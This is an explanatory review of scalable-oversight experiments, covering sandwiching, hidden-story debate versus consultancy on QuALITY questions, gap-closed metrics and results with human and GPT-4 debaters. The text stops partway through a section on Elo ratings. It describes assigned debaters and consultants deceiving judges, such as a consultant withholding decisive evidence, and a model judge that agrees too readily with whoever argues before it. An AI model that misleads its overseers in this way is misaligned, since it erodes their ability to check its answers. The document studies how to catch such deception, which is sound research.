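# Experiments that simulate an evaluator's lack of expertise by hiding information

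## Why researchers create a knowledge gap on purpose

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker evaluator supervise a system that knows more, or can do more, than the evaluator. It is needed because developers train language models partly on human ratings of the models' answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). When raters cannot tell a right answer from one that merely sounds right, this training rewards answers for sounding right. Researchers have proposed several remedies, most prominently a debate between two models in which a human picks the winner. Over the past few years, they have begun to test these remedies with people or weak language models as the judge, who must decide which answer is right but lacks something needed to decide alone.

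To score an oversight method, experimenters have to know the right answers so that they can count how often the judge finds them. The judge must also be unable to work out the answers alone, because otherwise the method isn't needed. Experimenters can't score answers in the situation that worries people, in which a system knows things that no human knows. In everyday chatbot use, the judge can often work out the answer without help. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) remarked in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that oversight methods were often more trouble than they were worth for the systems of the time. Experimenters therefore look for questions that someone can answer but the judge cannot.

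### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. The less capable group supervises the model, and the more capable group then checks how well the first group did. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

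Bowman and colleagues, who turned the proposal into an experiment, defined the three roles. The non-experts understand the task and try honestly to do it well, but they lack some skill or knowledge they would need to do it reliably or to tell whether the model has. The model has most or all of what the task requires but can't be relied on to use it. The experts can judge the work properly, but they take no part until the end of the experiment. Until then, the non-experts may not get any help from experts, including from anything experts wrote earlier. This rule matters because the non-experts stand in for people who will face a system better than any human expert and will have nobody to ask.

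Medical advice is one illustration. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with plenty of debunked research and amateur opinion. People without medical training try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or medical literature. Clinicians examine the result only once the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded. If the advice is bad, the researchers revise the method and the non-experts start again. The researchers hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, so that clinicians eventually don't need to check the result.

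### An answer key in place of experts

Many of the experiments that followed leave out experts, mostly for practical reasons such as expense. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on this line of research, Bowman (2023) described how GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, was built. People with PhD-level training wrote the questions. Other specialists from the same subfield confirmed that they could answer them, and then specialists from other fields tried them for half an hour or more, with web access, to confirm that outsiders do badly. All this work was needed to produce the questions, before any judge began supervising.

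Software is even more expensive to evaluate. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether non-experts could steer models that build websites. Reviewing whole codebases takes considerable expertise, and coding errors would have made the results harder to interpret, so they graded a written requirements document instead. To run the test at scale, they departed further from Cotra's design by using one language model as the grader and another as the non-expert.

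Some kinds of expert are also hard to find. After speaking with a representative of the data-labelling firm Surge AI, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why we're not founding a human data for alignment org* reported that the firm had signed up many programmers but had no real pool of people with medical expertise. This is one person's understanding of one conversation, but it is relevant because Surge recruited the participants for Bowman and colleagues, and the medical example would have needed the medical experts that Surge seems to have lacked.

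Disputed questions pose a different problem, because when a judge and an expert disagree on one, the experimenter cannot tell which of them is wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, point out that topics on which laypeople hold strong views, such as polarised political questions, often have no objective truth to grade against. They give this as the reason debate experiments almost always use questions with a settled answer.

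Bowman and colleagues therefore relaxed the original design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, so that an answer key could replace grading by experts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did the same in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and also replaced the non-expert people with weak language models, which are cheaper and quicker to run. Using an answer key leaves the top of the scale somewhat vague, because it doesn't measure how well an expert would have done with the same model's help.

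The answer key also means that the judge no longer has to be a layperson facing a specialist. The judge only has to be unable to reach the keyed answer alone, and an experimenter can arrange that for any literate adult or language model by withholding information. Carro and colleagues concede that every existing set-up, including their own, only approximates the gap between people and the systems they may one day have to supervise.

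### Three ways to make a non-expert

Researchers can create a knowledge gap by withholding a source text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters read a science-fiction story, while the judge started with only a question about it and two possible answers. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The judge learned about the story from what the debaters wrote and from verified quotes, excerpts that software had confirmed to appear word for word in the story. This is a hidden-information design, in which the judge counts as a non-expert because the experimenter withholds something that the other parties can read.

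A milder way is to limit reading time. In their experiment with QuALITY, Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to read a story of about 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes.

An experimenter can also create the gap without hiding anything from the judge, by choosing a field the judge never studied. The same researchers did this with MMLU, a benchmark that consists largely of practice-exam questions for school pupils, university students and professionals. Many of the questions require specialised knowledge.

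These arrangements produce two sorts of ignorance. An information gap is a difference in what the parties have seen, and it disappears once they have all read the source. If one colleague attended a meeting and another missed it, good minutes will close the information gap between them. A skill gap is a difference in concepts, training or reasoning ability, and it remains when everyone has the same material. A radiologist and a patient looking at the same X-ray have a skill gap, which the patient can't close by looking longer.

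Withholding a story creates something close to a pure information gap. Bowman noted in his talk that if a debate about a QuALITY story runs long enough, the debaters will have quoted the whole story, and the judge can then ignore the arguments and just read it. A time limit also mainly restricts information, although reading speed is a skill. Unfamiliar exam subjects are harder to classify. Some exam questions depend on a single fact or definition, and participants answering MMLU questions unaided could not search the web, so they probably lacked some information that they could have looked up. GPQA comes closer to a pure skill gap, since people from outside the field still did poorly with web access and plenty of time.

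Accuracy scores don't distinguish missing information from lower ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the asymmetry between a judge and its consultants by how often each answers correctly without help. It assumes that accuracy rises with capability and requires the judge to be less capable than at least one consultant. This definition is convenient for proofs, but a literature professor who has not read a story and a ten-year-old who has read it without understanding it would count as equally capable if they answered the same number of questions correctly. The professor, unlike the child, could fix this within an hour by reading the story.

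Whether information is hidden from the judge seems to affect results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the results of debate experiments as mixed, with gains in some settings and no effect in others, especially those where nothing is hidden from the judge.

### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Having made a judge who cannot answer alone, the experimenter has to decide who will help, and on what terms.

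In debate, two informed parties argue for opposing answers before the judge. The hope, as Michael and colleagues put it, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The judge then does not have to check every claim, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's false ones.

In consultancy, a judge questions one informed party, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half of the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates the output of a single expert who may be misleading them. A real model would probably be right more than half of the time, but the researchers fixed the rate at 50% so that neither answer would be favoured in advance in either debate or consultancy. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would therefore score 50%.

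Researchers use consultancy mostly as a baseline for debate, and it is a weak one. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object that a win for debate over consultancy shows only that evaluators do better when they hear both sides than when, half of the time, they hear only the wrong one.

In open consultancy, the informed party argues for the answer it believes, so a capable one is usually right. This is much closer to how people use a chatbot, but it makes accuracy an unreliable measure of oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine an extreme version in which the model picks its answer and the judge always believes it. With a truthful model and a weak judge, this would score better than any real oversight method, although nobody is overseeing anything. When they tried a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude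 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right just as often.

### Floor, ceiling and the share of the gap closed

If a judge reaches 70% accuracy with the help of a protocol, that is a good result if the judge would score 50% alone but a bad one if the judge would score 75%. Experimenters need a floor, which is the judge's accuracy with no help, and a ceiling, which is the accuracy of someone who has the full source or real expertise. Both are easy to measure when the experiment hides a text. Kenton and colleagues had the same judge model answer once without the article and once with it. The ceiling tends to be less certain for exam questions. Bowman and colleagues list 90% for experts on MMLU, but that figure is an earlier estimate of what a committee of experts would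 score, and no such committee took the test.

The share of the gap closed puts these numbers together:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy with the protocol − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

For example, if a judge scores 50% unaided (the floor) and 70% with the protocol, and the ceiling is 90%, the protocol adds 20 of a possible 40 points and closes half of the gap. If the judge had scored 60% unaided, the same 70% would close only a third of the gap (10 of 30 points).

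Hidden-text experiments somewhat inflate this measure. The unaided judge has seen none of the text, while the judge in a debate has seen whatever the debaters quoted, so part of the gain may come from having more to read. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make this objection to using the unaided judge as a baseline, and propose measuring how much a protocol favours truth over falsehood. The model argues for the true answer in one run and the false answer in another, and the judge gives a probability to the model's answer each time. The score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both answers probability 1, so the score is zero, as it should be. Most published experiments nevertheless report accuracy.

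A judge who knows nothing and guesses between two possible answers will be right half of the time on average, so the chance floor is 50%. With four options it is 25%. Scores vary in small samples, and on 100 two-answer questions a guesser will quite often score 45% or 55%. Invented stories keep judges close to chance because outside knowledge doesn't help with them. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

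But a measured floor can lie well above 50%, because the judge may already know the subject or one option may look implausible on its face. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge may not need the passage to answer questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When the judge is a language model, a story that is freely available online may well have been in its training data, so hiding the text may not create the intended knowledge gap.

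The floor can also differ greatly between judges facing the same material. On two-answer questions about recent science and technology, Carro and colleagues' human judges started at 48.49%, about what guessing would give. Language-model judges started at 79.58% when the researchers had not first induced a belief about the topic. With a ceiling of 100%, debate could add at most about 20 points to the models' accuracy, compared with more than 50 for the people.

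## Human debates about a story the judge cannot read

Most experiments that hide a text from the judge take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which a group at New York University built to test whether language models could understand a long text as a whole. At the time, most good models could process only a few hundred words. The group needed questions that readers could answer only if they read the text carefully, and such questions later turned out to suit tests of debate too.

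### Questions that defeat a skimmer

The researchers hired 22 freelance writers, most of whom had degrees or work experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and wrote ten questions about each text, with four possible answers each. About three quarters of the questions concern stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. Most of these stories are science fiction, and most date from the 1950s to the 1970s. The rest of the questions concern magazine articles and other non-fiction.

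Five annotators then tried each question under a time limit. They read the question and the options, had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and had five more seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. Three or five other annotators answered after reading the whole text with no time limit. They also reported whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the text a person would need to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting.

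The researchers kept the 6,737 questions that had a majority answer and that most untimed readers found clear. The hard subset of QuALITY consists of the 3,360 questions that most annotators got wrong when limited to 45 seconds. When new readers answered a sample of questions without a time limit, their majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on hard questions. A competent reader with half an hour can therefore usually answer a hard question without any special training.

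Answering a QuALITY question often doesn't require the whole story. Untimed readers said that 81.3% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, but that only 26.1% needed a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark for models that process long texts, found that extracting paragraphs was enough to solve most QuALITY questions. This matters for debate because a debater who knows the story can pick out the paragraph that settles the question. However, when Pang and colleagues used the correct answer to select excerpts for a model, its accuracy reached only 78.3%, about 15 points below people who had read everything. Part of that shortfall may have come from the model, which dated from 2021, rather than from the excerpts.

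Outside knowledge doesn't help a judge with an invented story, but the wording of the answer options may still hint at the correct one. Pang and colleagues trained models to answer without seeing the text, and the best scored 43.3% on the full set and 38.2% on the hard subset, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Two studies in which arguments didn't help

Several of the same researchers then tried debate on these questions in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They reduced each question to the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories. For each question, one argued for the right answer and another for the wrong one, each writing up to 500 characters and selecting one to three supporting snippets from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked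 their answer, five times as large for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question. They could open the whole story in that time, which judges in most later experiments could not do. They had only the story in one condition, the story and the snippets in another, and the story, the snippets and both arguments in a third. Every worker rotated through all three conditions with different questions.

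Snippets raised the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not raise it further. The researchers grouped the questions by how they had chosen the wrong answer. Across these groups, judges scored 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with snippets, and 67.7% to 71.7% with both snippets and arguments.

Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently. Neither argument rebutted the other, so the judge got two plausible cases and no help choosing between them. Distrust may also have contributed. Of the 91 workers who completed a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Workers who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them.

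The time limit is a less convincing explanation. In a pilot, accuracy barely changed between limits of 60 and 120 seconds. In the main experiment, judges took a median of 57 seconds with arguments and 54 without. Three extra seconds is too little time to read two arguments of several hundred characters, so the judges probably either skimmed them or read them instead of the story.

In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether rebuttals would help. They hired writers to rebut the existing arguments, again with snippets from the story. They also chose judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot. The judges again had access to the story and had five minutes per judgment. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, on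 a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining.

The counter-arguments made no significant difference. In the second judgment, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time when they had only the story and snippets. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. In both cases, they abstained on the remaining questions. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that it paid to abstain unless a judge was at least 75% sure, up from 60%. Judges abstained much more often, but the arguments still didn't help. Accuracy was 66.7% without them and 64.7% with them.

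Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers gave a sample an average score above seven out of ten, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments responded directly to the argument they were meant to attack. The questions may have been part of the problem. On some, one answer was plainly right, which put the writer defending the other at a severe disadvantage. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a reasonable person could have defended either answer. Parrish and colleagues suspected that these interpretive questions made reading comprehension especially difficult for debate, and left open whether debate would do better on highly technical tasks.

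### Hiding the story completely

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. They recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, since one debate could reveal the answer to another.

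The debates used hard questions about Gutenberg stories, but only those that every untimed annotator had answered correctly and that the annotators had said needed more than a sentence or two of context. This removed questions that a debater could settle with one short quote.

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and gives a probability for each.
2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be verified quotes from the story.
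3. The judge comments, asks questions or requests particular evidence, and updates the probabilities. The judge then either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.
4. If the debate continues, the debaters write one after the other under the same limits. The judge sees both speeches together, so that a slow reply doesn't give away who is lying, and then returns to step 3.
5. When the judge stops, the latest probabilities become the final decision and everyone learns the right answer.

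In consultancy, a single consultant had the combined allowance of both debaters, 1,500 characters per round with up to 500 characters of quotes, so the judge had as much text available per round as in a debate.

The researchers scored judges with this rule:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who continues twice and ends with 90% on the correct answer scores log₂(0.9) − 0.05 × 2, or about −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. If the judge had put 90% on the wrong answer, p would be 0.1 and the score would be about −3.42. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops immediately scores −1.

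The logarithm gives judges a reason to report what they believe, because exaggerating their confidence lowers their expected score. The penalty stops them from prolonging the debate until the debaters have quoted most of the story, but it is small enough that modest progress justifies another round. A judge who is 90% sure and reports it honestly expects to lose about 0.47 points through the logarithm, compared with about 0.40 at 92%. Moving from 90% to 92% therefore gains about 0.07 points, which is more than the 0.05-point penalty for another round. Judges competed on a leaderboard, but their pay didn't depend on their scores.

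One pair of transcripts, which the researchers say they cherry-picked, shows how an opposing debater can help the judge. In *The Cool War*, a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge must decide whether he wants to use them as scapegoats, which is the correct answer, or wants them to make trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours disturbances near the United States, and the judge initially gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge gave the correct answer a 99% probability.

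In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same remark about disturbances. The judge asked what evidence an opponent would use. The consultant mentioned that the police had arrested the Cubans but left out that Pashkov had framed them. After a much longer exchange, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and noted that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

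### How well the judges did

The researchers collected 413 sessions, all with human judges. The debaters and consultants were human in some sessions and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in others. The table gives the share of the gap closed in each condition, assuming a floor of 50% and a ceiling of 92.5%.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Share of the gap closed | Average rounds | Average judge score |
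|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 80% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 56% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 66% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 71% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

For human debate the calculation is (84 − 50) ÷ (92.5 − 50), which is 80%. The debaters, who had read the stories, rated whether the official answer to each question was correct. They called it a toss-up 10% of the time and wrong about 3% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling at about 92.5% by counting each toss-up as half right. They note that the true figure could be higher, since a reader may guess which answer the question writer intended even while disagreeing with it.

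The 50% floor is also an assumption, because no judges answered the questions without help. It is reasonable given that judges began 97% of debates by assigning each answer a probability between 35% and 65%. But someone who feels very unsure may still guess right more than half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a later study in which language models did the debating, reports a naive baseline of 60% for people. With a 60% floor here, human debate would close 74% of the gap and human consultancy 43%, which would widen debate's lead.

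Human debate beat human consultancy by ten points, a significant difference (p = 0.04). It was also the only condition in which judges scored better on average than the −1 they would have got by declaring 50–50 at the start. In the other three conditions, judges picked the right answer at least 74% of the time, but the penalties for extra rounds and confident mistakes outweighed what they learned.

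With GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy. GPT-4 debated poorly, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. It was also a poor liar. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but judges with a GPT-4 consultant chose correctly more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Judges have a strong reason to choose the other answer when a consultant lies clumsily, and are left in doubt when an honest consultant argues poorly.

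Michael and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. If true, this would be important, because debate would then improve as models do. The evidence here is thin, because neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human condition, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill at arguing. The next section covers experiments that vary the persuasiveness of model debaters directly.

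Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or just under 1,000 characters out of about 27,700, and consultants revealed 5.8%. The researchers infer that judges relied on the exchange with the debaters rather than piecing the story together from quotes. Judges did see too little to piece the story together, but the quotes could still have decided their verdicts, because 1,000 characters chosen by someone who knows the answer can include the decisive passage. The experiment had no condition in which judges saw the quotes without the arguments, so it can't separate the effects of the two. In the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, snippets alone accounted for the entire improvement.

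### Why judges got it wrong

The researchers read every human session that ended with the wrong answer and tagged it with one or more causes. Only about 25 consultancies and 24 debates ended with the wrong answer, so each session accounts for roughly four percentage points. The table gives the most common causes.

| Cause of the mistake | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | n/a |
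| Honest party failed to present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest party | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest party played to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest party did not respond to the other side | 0% | 21% |
| Judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |
| The question itself was faulty | 4% | 13% |
| Judge changed sides and stopped at once | 4% | 8% |

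In consultancy, the largest problem was missing evidence. A dishonest consultant can withhold a damaging passage, and a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know what to ask for. In debate, the opponent can supply the passage, and mistakes more often came from carelessness. The researchers think many of these mistakes could be prevented. A third of the mistaken debates ended after one round or immediately after the judge changed sides, and a rule requiring one more round would have given the honest debater a chance to respond.

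I would be cautious about that conclusion if the table were the only evidence, because it covers only sessions that went wrong and omits those in which judges stopped after one round and were right. Better debaters also wouldn't necessarily prevent the 46% of mistakes in which the honest side overlooked evidence, because, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, the dishonest side would presumably improve too.

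Some judges were much better than others. The top two got all 36 of their human debates right, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. When judges in human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. Bowman, who worked on the study, called the result both reassuring and worrying in his talk. The participants had come in for several hours a week over several months, yet judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

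### What changed between the null and the positive results

The three experiments drew on the same collection of questions, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | One-turn study | Two-turn study | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge could read | Whole story, for 90 seconds | Whole story, for five minutes per judgment | Verified quotes only |
| Length of the exchange | One argument per side | Arguments and counter-arguments | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
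| Could the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | Participants who also debated, with regular feedback |
| Comparison for debate | Story and snippets, no arguments | Story and snippets, no arguments | A consultant who was wrong half of the time |

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations. Their debaters had to expect another rebuttal at any time, so lying was riskier. Their judges could ask about whatever confused them. And their judges couldn't fall back on the story, whereas the earlier judges may have learned more by skimming it than by reading the arguments. The survey in the one-turn study fits this last explanation, since reading the arguments made no difference to accuracy there. (Michael and colleagues give the limit in both earlier studies as 90 seconds, but the judges in the two-turn study had five minutes, which makes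 the contrast in access even larger.)

Extra rounds alone may not explain much. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. However, those debates were between trained language models, and a fixed second turn differs from a conversation the judge can steer.

I think the last row of the table matters most. The earlier studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the relevant snippets. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed debaters help more than one consultant who is lying half of the time. Both results could be true, because arguments might add nothing once the judge has good excerpts, while an opponent might ensure that the judge gets them. None of the studies changed one feature at a time, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.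 Finding out would require testing the same debaters, judges and questions with and without access to the story, plus a condition with quotes alone.

### Uneven comparisons and a narrow gap

The comparison within the positive study also has weaknesses. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers only developed the consultancy condition in June and added GPT-4 in July. The mix of participants changed over those months. Judges in the later conditions had more experience of the task overall but were still learning how to question a consultant, so it isn't clear which condition the timing favoured.

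The researchers also used some stories and questions in more than one debate, so the sessions weren't fully independent. They checked whether results varied less within a story or question than across the whole dataset, and found that the results mostly didn't. Human debate still did better than human consultancy in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between judges, but the p-value of 0.0487 was only just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The model didn't account for practice or the date of the session.

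Michael and colleagues write that they "only address a limited notion of expertise gap", in which the debaters have a text that the judge lacks. They don't claim that debate would work equally well across larger gaps in knowledge, or when the debaters reason better than the judge. Their judges also began without strong opinions, so the experiment couldn't test whether debate can correct someone who is confidently mistaken. Michael (2024) later described hidden stories as a common proxy for sandwiching in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, and repeated that the human result covered only one domain.

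## Language-model debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues suspected that more skilled arguers make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. This is hard to test with people because an experimenter can't adjust a debater's skill. With language models, the experimenter can use a stronger model, train a model to win, or have it write several arguments and keep the best one. It is also cheap enough to run thousands of debates with models, and a model can argue against a copy of itself so that neither side is more skilled.

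Using models in place of people also causes problems. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so a chatbot assigned to defend the wrong answer sometimes concedes. The judge can then pick the right answer without weighing the arguments, which inflates accuracy. If the judge is also a model, it may have been trained on the story that the experiment is meant to hide from it.

### Checking whether the judge knows the story

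The QuALITY questions and answers are public, as are most of the stories, so a model's training data may include any of them. When training data includes test material, researchers call it contamination.

The usual way to check whether a judge already knows the story is to measure its accuracy when it sees only the question and the two answers. If it scores well above 50%, it may know the story. This no-text baseline is also the floor used to calculate the share of the gap closed.

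In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran this check partly to look for contamination. Their model judge scored 48%, which gives no sign that it remembered the stories. People scored 60%, although they had probably never read these decades-old stories. Perhaps the wording of the answers hinted at the correct ones, or perhaps people guessed luckily on the 24 questions in that test. A floor somewhat above 50% is therefore a reason to suspect contamination but doesn't prove it.

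A judge that scores near 50% from the question alone may still have seen the story in training. The question may contain too little to trigger its memory, but the debaters' quotes include characters' names and whole sentences, so the judge could recognise the story during the debate. Asking the judge to continue a quoted passage would test for this more directly.

### Training a debater and a judge together

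In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) asked whether models at the level of Anthropic's Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate. The debater read a QuALITY passage and wrote one argument for each of two answers. The judge saw both arguments but not the passage. Software checked the debater's quotes against the passage, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones.

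In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan dropped the exchange. Neither side saw the other's argument, and each tried to answer objections an opponent might raise.

The debater learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward came from the judge's raw scores for the two answers, z_A and z_B:

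reward for the argument for A = z_A − z_B

reward for the argument for B = z_B − z_A

If the judge gives A an 80% probability and B 20%, the difference is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39. The argument for A gets a reward of 1.39 and the argument for B gets −1.39. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so this part of the method would work on questions that nobody can answer. (An extra reward from a model that rated the arguments' general quality proved unnecessary.) The judge, however, was trained to predict the correct answers from the debates on 1,586 questions, and Radhakrishnan tested it on 500 others.

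| Training step | Judge with debate | Judge without debate or passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The judge trained without debates saw the same questions and answers but did no better on new ones. This suggests that the judge trained with debates learned to evaluate arguments, not just to spot answers that look right. Even if the ceiling were 100%, that judge would have closed about a third of the gap (10.7 of 33 points), and a lower ceiling would make the share larger.

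These gains provide little information about the debater's skill, because each accuracy figure averages over debaters of different strengths. Training made the debater more convincing, but Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debater's skill and the judge's accuracy.

The floor of 67% is also uncomfortably high, which means this judge was less of a non-expert than the design intended. The post doesn't explain why. The judge may have remembered some passages, or the wording of the answers may have helped it. QuALITY also includes non-fiction, where general knowledge can help.

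### Controlling quotes, length and persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues hid the stories from judges after debate had failed to help model judges when nothing was hidden. They used only science-fiction stories, and only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and most timed readers had got wrong. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote at the same time and could see their opponent's arguments from earlier rounds.

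Debaters had to mark their quotes. A program searched the story for an exact match to each quote, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labelled the quote as verified or unverified. Judges were supposed to trust only verified quotes, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

The researchers also controlled the length of arguments because model judges preferred longer ones even when they were worse. They asked debaters for about 100 words per argument and rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round, so a judge read at most 900 words in either protocol.

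To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-16 sampling. At each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument. A second model, which had no access to the story, read each version alongside a placeholder opposing argument that only claimed to be right. The debater then used the version that led the second model to assign the highest probability to the debater's answer. As with Radhakrishnan's reward, the selection did not depend on which answer was correct.

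The main experiment used GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, for the debaters, the consultants and the strongest model judge. For the human judges, the researchers recruited 30 people from a data-labelling platform and kept 21, choosing those who agreed with one another and explained their decisions well. They did not select for accuracy because that would have required knowing the right answers, which a real overseer would not have. The judges made 953 judgements in the final test.

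### What the judges scored

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help (floor) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full story (ceiling) | 92.5% | 89% |
| Share of the gap closed by consultancy | 13% | 62% |
| Share of the gap closed by debate | 63% | 97% |

For the model judge, debate closes 63% of the gap, calculated as (76 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48). Khan and colleagues report 60% on a larger set of 400 questions.

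The human figure of 97% is too high. Khan and colleagues didn't test people who had read the stories, and took the 89% ceiling from the readers in Pang and colleagues' study. Those readers had answered hard questions in general, whereas Khan and colleagues had removed every question that any untimed reader got wrong, so the true ceiling is probably higher. If it were 100%, debate would close 70% of the gap and consultancy 45%. The human floor is also uncertain, because it came from a separate set of questions.

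Human judges did much better than the model judge when hearing from a consultant. The model judge scored only 54%, and a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* attributes this to the model judge's tendency to agree, since GPT-4-Turbo sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. This tendency matters less in a debate, where the judge cannot agree with both sides. It may therefore account for much of debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with the model judge. With human judges, who are less easily led, the lead was ten points, the same as in the study with human debaters.

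Khan and colleagues also tested whether letting judges ask questions helps. The human judges questioned the debaters between rounds in some debates and read a finished transcript in others. Accuracy was the same. Michael and colleagues had suggested that questions were one reason their debates worked when earlier ones hadn't, and this result counts against that explanation, at least for these debaters. Debate beat consultancy both with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and with live questions (p = 0.048). All 953 judgements concerned the same 47 questions, so the results are better evidence of how different people judge these debates than of how debate would work on other stories.

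The human judges in debates were, if anything, underconfident in their verdicts. When the researchers discarded judgements of finished transcripts made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the judgements remained, and 94% of the remaining ones were correct. Combining several judges' verdicts on the same question, with more weight for confident ones, raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The model judge was overconfident, so its confidence was a poorer guide to which verdicts to trust.

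### Do better debaters help the judge?

To compare debaters, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) ÷ 400))

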